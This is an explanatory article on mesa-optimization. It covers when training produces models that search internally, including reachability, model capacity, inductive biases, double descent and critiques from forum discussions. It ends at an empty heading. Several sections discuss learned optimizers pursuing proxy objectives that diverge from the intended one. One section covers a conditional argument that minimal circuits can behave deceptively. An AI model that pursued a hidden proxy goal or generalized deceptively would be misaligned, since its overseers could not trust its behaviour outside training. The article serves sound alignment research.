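# Reachability and model capacity as conditions favoring mesa-optimization

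## What a mesa-optimizer is, and when training would favor one

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained machine learning model, such as a neural network, internally searches for outputs that score well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and asked when training would produce such a model. Some of their answers concern the task the model learns. Others concern the training process and the model, including reachability (how hard it is for training to find a given algorithm) and model capacity (how large a set of algorithms training could find in the model).

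### Definitions

To train a neural network, programmers specify a measure of performance and a training process, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's parameters step by step to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the measure of performance the base objective. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible parameter settings. So does a program that plans a route by comparing routes. If the trained model also meets the definition, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select its outputs is the mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" comes from Greek and is used here as the opposite of "meta".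 "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running this type of algorithm, not to a smaller agent that has emerged inside it.

Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever internal criterion gave good results on the training data, and that criterion may not match the base objective on other data. Evan Hubinger gave an example in a 2021 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Suppose training rewards a model for reaching the end of small mazes, and a green arrow always marks the end. The programmers then place the model in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that navigates skillfully to the arrow rather than the end has learned to solve mazes but with the wrong objective, and its behavior in training could not have revealed this.

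Mesa-optimization raises two safety concerns. A system could end up running a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended. Even if they wanted such a procedure, it could optimize for a different objective from the one they specified.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate mesa-optimization with biological evolution, which selects organisms for genetic fitness. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution has tuned, while human brains search for ways to reach goals. Those goals seldom include spreading one's genes, and some people decide to have no children. They call this "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

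### Why the definition concerns internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system's behavior achieves from the algorithm the system implements. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, through the space of possible tools. They view most image classifiers the same way, since training has optimized them for low error but they do not in general optimize anything themselves.

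One could instead define an optimizer by its behavior, as anything that acts as if it pursued a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal an observer would infer this way the behavioral objective, and they point out that even a brick has one. The bottle cap's behavioral objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninformative.

On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, argued for a behavioral definition. He reasoned that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and researchers can say little about the internals of networks, so claims about behavior should be easier to establish. Hubinger agreed with the premises but replied that behavior in training isn't enough to tell a model that searches from one that applies a set of heuristics, because the two can give identical outputs on every training example and then act very differently on new ones. Which one training produces depends on its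 inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favor one model over another that performs equally well. This bias acts on internal properties, such as how simple an algorithm is, so a theory of when optimizers arise has to describe their internals.

The choice has drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one because people can't interpret neural networks well. They also assumed that a model that searches will have a coherent objective, but noted that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

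### Tuning heuristics or searching at run time

Tic-tac-toe has 765 essentially different positions, and a player who follows eight rules in order of priority (win if possible, otherwise block, and so on) never loses. A model trained on the game does not need search, because a simple algorithm that implements these rules already plays perfectly. Search would help a model trained on chess. Tromp, in *John's Chess Playground*, estimates the number of legal chess positions at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴, and almost every game soon reaches a position that no training set contains.

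The base optimizer can do the work of finding good moves during training, by tuning heuristics that the finished model merely applies, or the model can do it at run time, by comparing moves in the position before it. Hubinger and colleagues thought the first approach was generally better for many models of their day, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Varied tasks make run-time search more favorable, because a search only has to find a good answer for the current situation, not a heuristic that works in every situation that arises. In a novel situation, a searching model can adjust at once, but the base optimizer can correct a bad heuristic only afterwards, through more training.

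"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses chess as its main example. The best chess programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. The paper argues that if someone could train an ordinary network to play well without the hand-coded search, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

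In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network, with 270 million parameters, to predict how the engine Stockfish would value each legal move. A fixed rule then plays the move with the highest prediction, without looking at later positions. In fast games against humans on the site Lichess, this system reached grandmaster level, with a rating of 2895 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. Explicit search still adds considerable strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among engines, Leela Chess Zero rated 2292 when its move-choosing network played alone and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search. For AlphaZero, whose design Leela follows, the corresponding ratings were 1777 and 2470. The top engines also still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings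 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 2026, on a different scale from the Lichess one.

So strong chess does not require hand-coded search. The evidence on whether it requires learned search comes from the internals of Leela's move-choosing network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a simple predictor on the network's internal activations. In positions where the network finds a single best line, the predictor recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also found that these representations of future moves affect which move the network plays. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence of several alternative lines, though the results varied a lot with the position.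 According to Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, the network processes different candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. This is partway to search, but look-ahead alone does not meet the 2019 definition, which also requires an explicit objective that the model uses to select among plans.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favored the correct move but its final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play overrode it. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Learned look-ahead and learned heuristics evidently coexist in this network, so whether it is an optimizer or a collection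 of heuristics seems to be a matter of degree.

### Compression

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason to expect search, which does not depend on variety. Base optimizers tend to favor simpler algorithms. When good performance requires a complicated policy, a search procedure can be a short way to encode it, because the model can store instructions for finding the right actions instead of the actions themselves.

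Their example is a model that must output a path through a single maze. It could store the route turn by turn, but a route with 10,000 unpatterned left-or-right choices takes 10,000 bits to describe. A procedure for finding a path through any maze fits in a few lines of code, however large the maze. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on this one maze could therefore produce a model that solves all mazes.

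The argument applies only to tasks with structure that a short procedure can exploit. Chess, Go and shogi have such structure, since one strategy (tree search guided by heuristics) works in every position. Random labels have none, so a classifier that has to learn them cannot compress them. For the single maze, whether the argument holds depends on how strongly training favors short descriptions, which the example does not show.

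Based on the point about variety, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one. They also suspected that tasks involving people carry extra risk. People often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts them may need machinery for reasoning about optimization, and it could reuse it to do optimization of its own.

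### A toy model of the trade-off

The argument from variety has a simple mathematical form. It measures optimization in bits, a unit that Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defined by asking what share of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. If the share is one in 1,024, the process has halved the space of possibilities ten times and exerted ten bits. Yudkowsky also noted, of the chess computer Deep Blue, that its programmers paid the cost of optimization once, while the machine had to optimize each game individually. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues turns on the same contrast. Its quantities are:

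- N, the number of different instances that make up the environment, each of which needs a completely distinct policy;
- P, the optimization power that the base optimizer applies, in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- x, the optimization power that the trained model applies at run time to the instance before it;
- f(x), the part of P that the base optimizer must spend to obtain a model capable of x bits of search.

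What remains of P after that purchase, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics. Since no two instances share a policy, the tuning spreads over all N of them and each receives (P − f(x))/N bits. Search does not spread in this way, because the model directs all x bits at whichever instance it faces. The base optimizer then picks the x that maximizes the total for each instance:

(P − f(x))/N + x, subject to f(x) ≤ P.

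Setting the derivative to zero gives −f′(x)/N + 1 = 0, or f′(x) = N. One more bit of search requires f′(x) bits of training, which could instead have added f′(x)/N bits of tuning to every instance. If f′(x) rises with x, adding search is worthwhile until the tuning lost per instance reaches one bit. More varied environments have a larger N, so they justify using more training for each additional bit of search.

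The following numbers are this report's own and are only illustrative. Let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so f′(x) = 2x and the best x is N/2, as long as x² does not exceed 10,000. The last column adds a fixed 3,000 to f for any model that searches at all.

| N | Best x | Total without search | Total with search | Total with search and entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 702.5 |
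| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 100 (the limit) | 10 | 100 | about 84 |

With ten instances, search improves the total by a quarter of one percent. With a hundred, search raises the total by 25 bits to 125, of which tuning still supplies 75. With a thousand, the formula f′(x) = N gives x = 500, far above the budget, so all of P goes into search and the total is ten times what tuning alone would give.

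It is natural to add a fixed overhead to the model, because a search procedure may need several working parts before it is of any use. The best nonzero amount of search stays the same at N = 10 and N = 100, but using no search is now better in both cases. At N = 100, search gives 95 bits, compared with 100 without it. At N = 1,000, the budget now allows an x of only about 84, which is still far more than 10. Search starts to do better than no search near N = 110. If the overhead were larger than P, search would not help at any level of variety.

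Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. Critics dispute the assumption that f is independent of the environment. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. The requirement that every instance need a completely distinct policy is also severe. Chess positions share many patterns, so tuning on one helps with others, and the effective N is much smaller than the number of positions. This may be part of why Ruoss and colleagues' network plays so well.

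The model also assumes that the base optimizer can compare every value of x at once and obtain the search procedure by expending f(x). Gradient descent can't do this, because it changes the model being trained in small steps from its current state. In the example with N = 1,000, where f(x) includes an initial amount needed for any search, the first bit of search lowers the total from 10 to about 8, and the total does not pass 10 again until x exceeds about 3. The formula still favors search in this case, but it doesn't show whether small training steps could reach it.

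## The 2019 case: five features of the training process and the model

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "reachability" for whether small training steps can lead to search. It is one of five features of the training process and the model that they expected to affect how often mesa-optimizers arise. They argued for all five from theory. They thought mesa-optimization would mainly occur in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and that inducing it then would therefore probably require an artificial setup.

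| Feature | Effect on mesa-optimization | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Favors it where a path exists | Training in small steps finds only what it can approach through gradual improvement |
| Model capacity | Mixed | A large capacity includes more algorithms; a small one forces compression |
| Inductive biases | Simplicity favors it, a run-time penalty disfavors it | Search is short to describe but slow to run |
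| Statefulness | Favors it | Stored results give a computation more time |
| Hard-coded optimization | Disfavors it | Built-in search leaves less for learned search to do |

### Reachability

Almost all training methods use local search, which improves a model by making small changes to it. Gradient descent works this way, and so do genetic algorithms, which vary a set of candidate solutions and keep the better ones. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that developers would train more advanced systems by local search too.

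Such a process can miss an algorithm that performs very well if all the algorithms near it perform poorly. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer only if there is a path to it along which performance rises approximately monotonically, with few and small setbacks. Optimization algorithms are complex, and a significant portion of one might have to be in place before performance improves at all. Whether training reaches a mesa-optimizer then depends largely on how well it can escape local optima, points where every small change makes the model worse although better models exist elsewhere.

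A simple formula, which is not in the paper, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose search adds a × b × c to a model's score, where a is how well the model generates options, b is how well it predicts their results, and c is how well it compares them, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope of the score with respect to a is then b × c. If b and c are both 0.01, the slope is 0.0001, so gradient descent gets almost no signal to improve a. If both are 0.5, the slope is 2,500 times as steep. The problem is less severe if some parts are useful on their own. For example, if predicting results also improves the model's heuristics, training may raise b to 0.5 even while c is still 0.01, and the slope for a becomes 50 times as steep.

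Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about which objective a mesa-optimizer would have. Local search adjusts each parameter given the current state of all the others, so the benefit of a new subprocess depends on which subprocesses the model already has. Those that depend on few others should therefore develop first. They infer that a mesa-optimizer would probably begin by pursuing a proxy, something that correlates with the base objective in training, because pursuing the base objective itself would also require modeling how the proxy relates to that objective.

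By the same reasoning, search could develop in steps. A chess network benefits from judging positions well even if it never looks ahead, so it could learn to do this first and later use the ability in a search. But this doesn't show that each remaining step would improve performance.

### Model capacity

The version of the paper published as forum posts calls model capacity "algorithmic range", which makes it clearer that capacity depends on more than the number of parameters. A tabular model, which learns a separate output for every input, can never be a mesa-optimizer, however many entries it has. Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers were more likely in architectures that can perform a wide range of computations. Their examples are recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and neural Turing machines, which can also read from and write to an external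 memory.

The more algorithms a model can implement, the more likely it is that they include a mesa-optimizer that training can find. This matters only if training rewards search. Even a very large network gains nothing from search in tic-tac-toe, for example.

Capacity might also make search easier to reach. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains many subnetworks and that training amplifies the ones that happen to be close to a good solution. If the hypothesis is right, Hubinger said, a large enough network might start out with something close to a search procedure, because the number of possible subnetworks grows combinatorially with the network's size.

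The paper also describes an opposing pressure. A model's size strictly limits the complexity of the functions it can represent. Training that selects for performance will "squeeze out" as much performance as possible within that limit, which favors compressed policies such as search.

In the maze example, the two effects combine so that more capacity first makes search possible and then makes it unnecessary. Storing the route takes 10,000 bits. Suppose a general procedure for solving mazes takes 2,000 bits in some network. A model with room for 1,000 bits can hold neither. A model with room for 5,000 can hold only the procedure, so it must search to perform well. A model with room for 50,000 can hold either, and performance on this maze no longer favors one over the other. What a model that large learns depends on its inductive biases and on which solution is easier to reach.

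Hubinger and colleagues call a large capacity "both a blessing and a curse". A mesa-optimizer with too little capacity may be unable to represent the base objective accurately, and will then pursue an approximation of it. More capacity reduces this error but makes a mesa-optimizer more likely to arise. They add that the effect of capacity on other kinds of misalignment is unclear.

### Inductive biases

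The argument from compression relies on a bias toward simple solutions. Programmers can build in this bias, for example by penalizing large parameters or by making different parts of a network share weights. Even without these measures, neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their training data than a complicated one.

It is less certain how simple search is inside a neural network. Hubinger said on AXRP that search seems to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can implement it. But this measure doesn't fully capture the biases of gradient descent, and Hubinger did not know how much of a network's parameter space search procedures occupy.

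A penalty on run time disfavors search, because it encourages the base optimizer to tune heuristics in advance. Hubinger compared a search procedure with a lookup table that gives identical outputs. The table is faster because it doesn't have to generate and compare options each time, but it takes up vastly more space. A preference for shallow networks has a similar effect to a time penalty, because search needs successive steps and a shallow network allows few. The drawback of a time penalty is that, if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty favors one with an easily computed proxy over one that has to work out what the base objective requires.

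Hubinger and colleagues also mention an information funnel in evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's design to be compressed. Deep learning, by contrast, sets each weight directly.

### The minimal-circuit conjecture

If penalizing computation discourages search, the solution to a problem that uses the least computation might not search at all. Hubinger and colleagues made a "speculative conjecture" along these lines about Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

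The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a similar problem in *Open question* (2018), which asked whether a minimal circuit could be a "daemon", an algorithm with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. Christiano suspected that it could not, because if a circuit reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict. This intuition is hard to prove because the parts of a computation can be so tangled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. Christiano did not think the answer had much direct practical importance, since almost all realistic training strongly favors simplicity.

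In September 2019 Hubinger gave a conditional counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* It concerns deceptive behavior, which the post defines broadly as generalizing in a way that produces a malign failure. The argument starts with a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". It makes two assumptions:

- The smallest circuit that achieves a given average performance on these tasks works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
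- On at least one of the tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.

Hubinger then combines the tasks into one large task that starts with one of them chosen at random. Achieving the required performance on this task is the same as achieving it on average across the set, so the same circuit is minimal for both. The large task therefore has a minimal circuit that behaves deceptively on some inputs. This can happen because the policy found by the fastest search is not necessarily the fastest to run.

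The counterexample does not settle the conjecture about mesa-optimizers. A circuit that searches for a good policy would normally count as a mesa-optimizer itself, so making the first assumption amounts to assuming the conjecture is false. Hubinger's reason for the assumption was that a lookup table grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time for each one. With enough problems, learning should become more efficient.

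A reader objected that the smallest circuit should contain the right policy directly, because requiring efficiency would remove the search and keep only its result. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. For a large enough set of such functions, it seems hard to do better than something like gradient descent. The reader agreed that a lookup table would not work for infinitely many inputs but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than search, though neither of them had a proof.

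### Statefulness and hard-coded optimization

A model that can store intermediate results and use them later has more time to complete a computation. Without storage, a model must finish the computation by the time it produces its output, which implicitly penalizes slow algorithms such as search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected statefulness to favor mesa-optimizers. Recurrent networks have a simple form of state, and a language model gains another when it writes out a chain of thought and reads it back.

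Statefulness also affects whether search is simple for a network to implement. A reader of Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) argued that search algorithms are short mainly because they repeat the same steps in a loop. A basic feedforward network uses each weight only once per forward pass, so every repetition needs its own weights, which training has to learn separately. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel rather than in a sequential loop. Recurrent networks do reuse their weights in sequence. If this is right, the argument from compression is much weaker for a single forward pass than for a model that can store and reuse its results, and search is also harder for training to reach in a single pass.

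Programmers can instead build an optimization algorithm into the model and have training supply only the objective. The stronger the built-in optimization, the less the model gains by learning its own. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of hand-coded tree search, as in chess programs. On AXRP, Hubinger added that the built-in search may be the wrong kind for the problem, and that mesa-optimization could then still arise inside the learned components.

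A recent architecture with built-in optimization comes from von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*. Each of its "Mesa layers" converts the text so far into pairs of vectors, called keys (k) and values (v), and finds the linear map Φ that best predicts the values from the keys. It does so by minimizing

½ Σ ζᵢ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ).

The factors ζᵢ can give older tokens less weight, and the second term penalizes large entries in Φ. At each token, the layer solves this problem with the conjugate gradient method, a standard algorithm that approaches the solution step by step and takes more steps for some sequences than for others. At 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent networks tested, but it needed more computation at run time. It also had lower overall prediction error than transformers of the same size,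 although transformers were better at recalling information from the context.

In MesaNet, the programmers chose the solver and the form of the objective, while training determines the keys and values. The results show that built-in optimization can be useful in a language model. They do not test the 2019 prediction, because von Oswald and colleagues compared performance and did not measure how much search the rest of the network had learned.

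### Double descent

The argument that small models favor search because they have to compress may also apply to larger models. In "Inductive biases stick around", posted in December 2019, Hubinger argued that larger models can be under just as much pressure toward simplicity. His argument relies on double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak around the size where the model can just fit all its training data, then falls again. A similar pattern can occur with longer training.

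Beyond the peak, all the models fit the training data perfectly, yet the larger ones do better on new data, so Hubinger concluded that the improvement has to come from inductive bias. A model that can only just fit the data has few ways to do so. A larger model has many more, and training can find a simpler one. If gradient descent is biased roughly toward simplicity, then among models that fit the data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler. Hubinger used "simpler" to refer to something like the essential complexity of the learned function, not the number of parameters.

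On this account, a large model can hold a search procedure and is also biased toward compressed solutions. Hubinger also concluded on AXRP that more computation, either in training or at run time, makes mesa-optimizers more likely. This qualifies the 2019 argument that developers should generally expect heuristics when they use far more computation to train a model than to run it.

Hubinger limited the claim to models with zero training error. Before that point, a larger model can be more complex than a smaller one. A reader noted that double descent disappears if developers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving, as they commonly do. Hubinger accepted that this would remove the peak but maintained that larger models still have better inductive biases.

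Another reader questioned what "simple" means. A function can be smooth, meaning that small changes to its input change its output only a little, and still take a long description. The case for mesa-optimizers requires a bias toward short descriptions. If gradient descent mainly favors smooth functions, double descent gives little reason to expect search. Even a bias toward short descriptions might lead to compressed solutions other than search.

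*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) supports the part of Hubinger's account which holds that a model can have a wide range of solutions available and still be biased toward simple ones. It argues that double descent and the success of very large networks are not unique to neural networks, and attributes them to "soft inductive biases", which favor some solutions without ruling the others out. This does not settle whether search is one of the simple solutions.

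### Path dependence and the type of training

How much reachability matters depends on how much the path of training affects the final model. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger distinguished high from low path dependence. When path dependence is high, separate training runs can produce very different models, so it matters what has to develop first, how long the path to a given model is, and how much each step improves performance. When it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happened early on.

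Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers trained the language model BERT further on the same data in separate runs, the resulting models sometimes generalized in completely different ways. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, can also succeed in some runs and fail in others. As evidence for low path dependence, small networks trained on arithmetic can go for a long time without learning the general rule and then converge on an exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent has about the same probability of producing a particular solution as randomly sampling networks and keeping those that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence and regarded the two cases as ends of a continuum.

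When path dependence is high, the lack of a gradual path to search could prevent it from developing, even if it would be the best solution. When path dependence is low, this matters much less, and the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can represent a search procedure and whether the inductive biases favor it.

By November 2025, Hubinger placed more weight on the type of training than on scale. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* deals with the broader risk of misaligned models. It reports that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, still produced predictors rather than agents even after developers had scaled it up substantially. Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pre-training alone at 5–10% in early 2024 and lowered it to 1–5% in November 2025.

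Hubinger was still most concerned about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, and called this the threat closest to the 2019 paper. Success at such tasks requires a coherent agent that optimizes for long-term goals, so enough training on them should tend to produce one. Hubinger thought developers had so far done little of this training but were clearly moving toward it. This fits the paper's condition that capacity leads to mesa-optimizers only if training rewards them. It is weak evidence about search itself, because a predictor could run a search internally without behaving like an agent.

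## The case that heuristics suffice and that the conditions are unclear

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, their account of when mesa-optimizers arise, on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019. Commenters there raised the first objections to its argument, questioning both the idea of model capacity and the need for search. Later critics asked whether search was the right thing to look for.

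### What capacity measures

A commenter asked how "algorithmic range", the post's term for model capacity, differed from inductive bias and from expressivity (the range of functions a model can represent). The commenter would have attributed the advantages of recurrent networks and neural Turing machines to inductive bias. Another comment noted that a lookup table seems to have a narrow algorithmic range but a high capacity.

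A co-author of the paper replied that range and capacity were "basically the same thing", except that the authors cared more about which general procedures a model can learn than about how many layers it has. The co-author then changed the paper's term to "model capacity" to avoid confusing machine learning researchers.

The point about lookup tables still holds after the renaming. A table with an entry for every chess position could store the move a perfect search would choose, but it could never run a search. The number of functions a model can represent is therefore a poor guide to whether it can implement search. The paper's definition of capacity also counts only algorithms that the base optimizer could find, so capacity overlaps with reachability. If some setting of the parameters implements a search procedure but gradient descent could not find it, that procedure does not count toward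 capacity.

This ambiguity matters because developers can enlarge a model in several ways. Extra layers allow more successive steps, which search needs. Wider layers mainly let the network do more in parallel, which may suit a large collection of heuristics better.

### Chess and larger models

A commenter also disputed the claim that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, noting that with enough time and memory the network could become a table of perfect moves. The authors accepted this and added a footnote that assumes "reasonable computational constraints".

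Chess has far too many positions for such a table, but the commenter expected a very large bundle of learned heuristics to play well, given enough capacity and training, and bet that AlphaZero's network would keep improving with size even without tree search at run time. The commenter added that AlphaZero's search works because its programmers gave it the exact rules. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft and Dota, had no built-in search, and most of the optimization happened during training. The commenter acknowledged that these networks might have learned to search in ways nobody could see.

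An author replied that AlphaZero without its tree search was, as far as the author knew, about as strong as an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. The author suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full system. On this view the difference is one of degree, with heuristics doing fairly well in a varied environment and heuristics plus optimization doing better. The commenter disagreed, arguing that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance and that, even if the current network did run something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training probably would not.

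This last claim is the most direct challenge to the idea that capacity favors mesa-optimizers. It resembles the maze example, in which a model that can store the whole route no longer needs to solve the maze. The grandmaster-level network of 2024 supports the commenter's point about playing strength, but a rating can't show whether search disappears as a network grows.

Another commenter proposed a game in which heuristics seemingly can't replace search. It uses SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits with no discernible relation to the original. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the game replaces the string with its hash. The first player wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns. With no pattern to rely on, a player has to compute where each move leads.

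The two-player version is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It always starts from an empty string, so players only move in 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 1,023 positions, and a small table could store the right move for each. The commenter also suggested a version with one player and a random starting string, which has far too many positions to memorize, so playing it well requires search. A player who can compute the hash needs to try about two of the 1,024 possible sequences, on average, to find a winning one. But gradient descent would probably never discover this strategy, because a partly correct version of SHA-256 predicts the final bit no better than a coin toss, which gives training no signal to improve it.

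The first commenter conceded the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them, which makes the narrower claim difficult to test. The other suggested that machine learning is itself a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The first replied that humans learn well without searching, though that depends on how loosely one uses the word "search". The second described a child playing logic puzzles who starts each new game with trial and error and a lot of backtracking, gradually learns to recognize solutions earlier, and goes back to trial and error when the puzzles get harder. The first commenter agreed that simulating moves under known rules looks like search, but thought that people usually lack a good enough model of their situation to do it.

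### The knowledge that search needs

The paper's toy model assumes that f(x), the effort needed to obtain a search procedure, is the same in every environment, since optimization is a general algorithm. A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless only systems like AIXI count as optimizers. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, which no real computer could do. A practical search needs knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work the base optimizer has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a graph is hard in general but easy if all the links have a direction and none of them form a loop. A solver that exploits this structure is fast only on graphs that have it, and the ability to exploit it has to be built into the solver.

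An author agreed that the difficulty of obtaining optimization varies and softened the assumption to "relatively independent", but still suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they need rather than in how hard it is to obtain. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the discussion went no further.

A small change to the toy model, which neither of them proposed, shows why this matters. Suppose search works in an instance only if training has built in c bits of knowledge about that instance, so that f(x) = x² + cN. With P = 10,000 and c = 5, search improves the total only once N exceeds 20. At N = 2,000, the knowledge alone would use up the training budget. More variety therefore favors search up to a point, then rules it out. If one body of knowledge serves every instance, as the rules of chess do, the number of bits needed stays fixed as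 N grows and the paper's conclusion still holds.

Search that worked in training can also fail in new situations. One commenter argued that search generalizes well only if a system can accurately determine its options, their consequences, and how good those consequences would be. The commenter thought it "extremely unclear" that a mesa-optimizer could do all of this. Errors accumulate over a long plan. A model that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time will get a whole ten-step plan right only about 35% of the time. A searching model's predictions depend on training just as heuristics do, which weakens the argument that it can adjust at once to a novel situation.

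*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes a related objection to the argument from compression. Search uses computation and memory that the network could have used to run a better policy. The post argues that any bias gradient descent may have toward short descriptions is far too weak to make up for this. The conclusion covers only search and does not rule out other kinds of internal optimization.

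One general way to generate a heuristic is to solve a simplified version of a problem and use the answer as a guide. The post's author later accepted this as a strong reason to expect something like A*, a pathfinding algorithm that uses heuristics to decide which routes to explore, but still rejected the compression argument for current networks. The objection that search takes too much computation is also weaker for reasoning models, which use a great deal of run-time computation on long chains of thought, though a long chain of thought does not necessarily compare alternatives.

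### Whether a capable model has a separate objective

A commenter expected capable models to be messier than the 2019 definition implies. Such models might have broad abilities that transfer to new domains, but no "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities for pursuing it. In that case, there may be no single answer to what the model would optimize in an unfamiliar situation. The commenter pointed to humans, who are often unsure of their goals and sometimes appear to change them. Someone may want a family, for instance, and later decide to devote their life to public service.

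Another commenter asked whether a messy design would be much more efficient. If it isn't, and the cleaner structure proves safer, developers could use interpretability tools to push a model toward that structure. The first commenter suspected that the messy design was more efficient, mainly because humans and animals seem to have it, but thought developers might well build something more interpretable than evolution did. This commenter did not claim that messy systems would be safe. A system that changes its objective could be more dangerous than one with a fixed objective.

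*Clarifying mesa optimization* also predicts that mesa-optimizers will use a complicated stack of heuristics that borrows elements from several clean optimization procedures. Human chess players, similarly, don't run a full tree search in their heads. If mesa-optimizers work this way, results about search in toy models will be hard to transfer to larger ones.

### Optimization without search

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can generate many candidates, evaluate them and output the best, while a control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and choose among the results, so it corrects its course as it flies. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its steering from a formula. Such a missile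 pursues a goal competently but isn't an optimizer under the paper's definition, because it doesn't compare alternatives. Demski noted that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, but thought that systems become agent-like before that stage.

One of the paper's authors endorsed the distinction between selection and control, and argued for focusing on selection because a system that selects will still choose an output that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and considered the vagueness of the terms the biggest worry about the subject.

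The distinction affects which conditions matter. Demski observed that the argument from compression does not apply to controllers, but that some, like the missile, could still be simple. A penalty on run time would not remove them either, since they spend no computation on search. The author doubted that this would extend to harder tasks. If the missile also had to pick a good target and evade countermeasures, formulas alone might not be enough. Neither could say how sophisticated a system could become without search.

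Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought in June 2019 that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control. Shah still thought a learned optimizer was quite likely if developers ever built artificial general intelligence, because gradient descent seemed too weak to produce such a system's abilities on its own.

In 2020, Demski considered models that keep getting better at a task after training has fixed their parameters. For example, where rain tends to follow rain, a model's forecasts for a rainy spell improve after the first wet day. This resembles learning but requires only a good model of the weather. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good enough model begins to look like a general learning algorithm, with no obvious point at which it becomes one. Shah regarded this kind of behavior as almost no evidence of search, since any capable policy has to respond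 to what it observes. Hubinger argued that some of the learning must happen inside the model, because the base optimizer can update it only after it has acted.

### Whether humans would qualify

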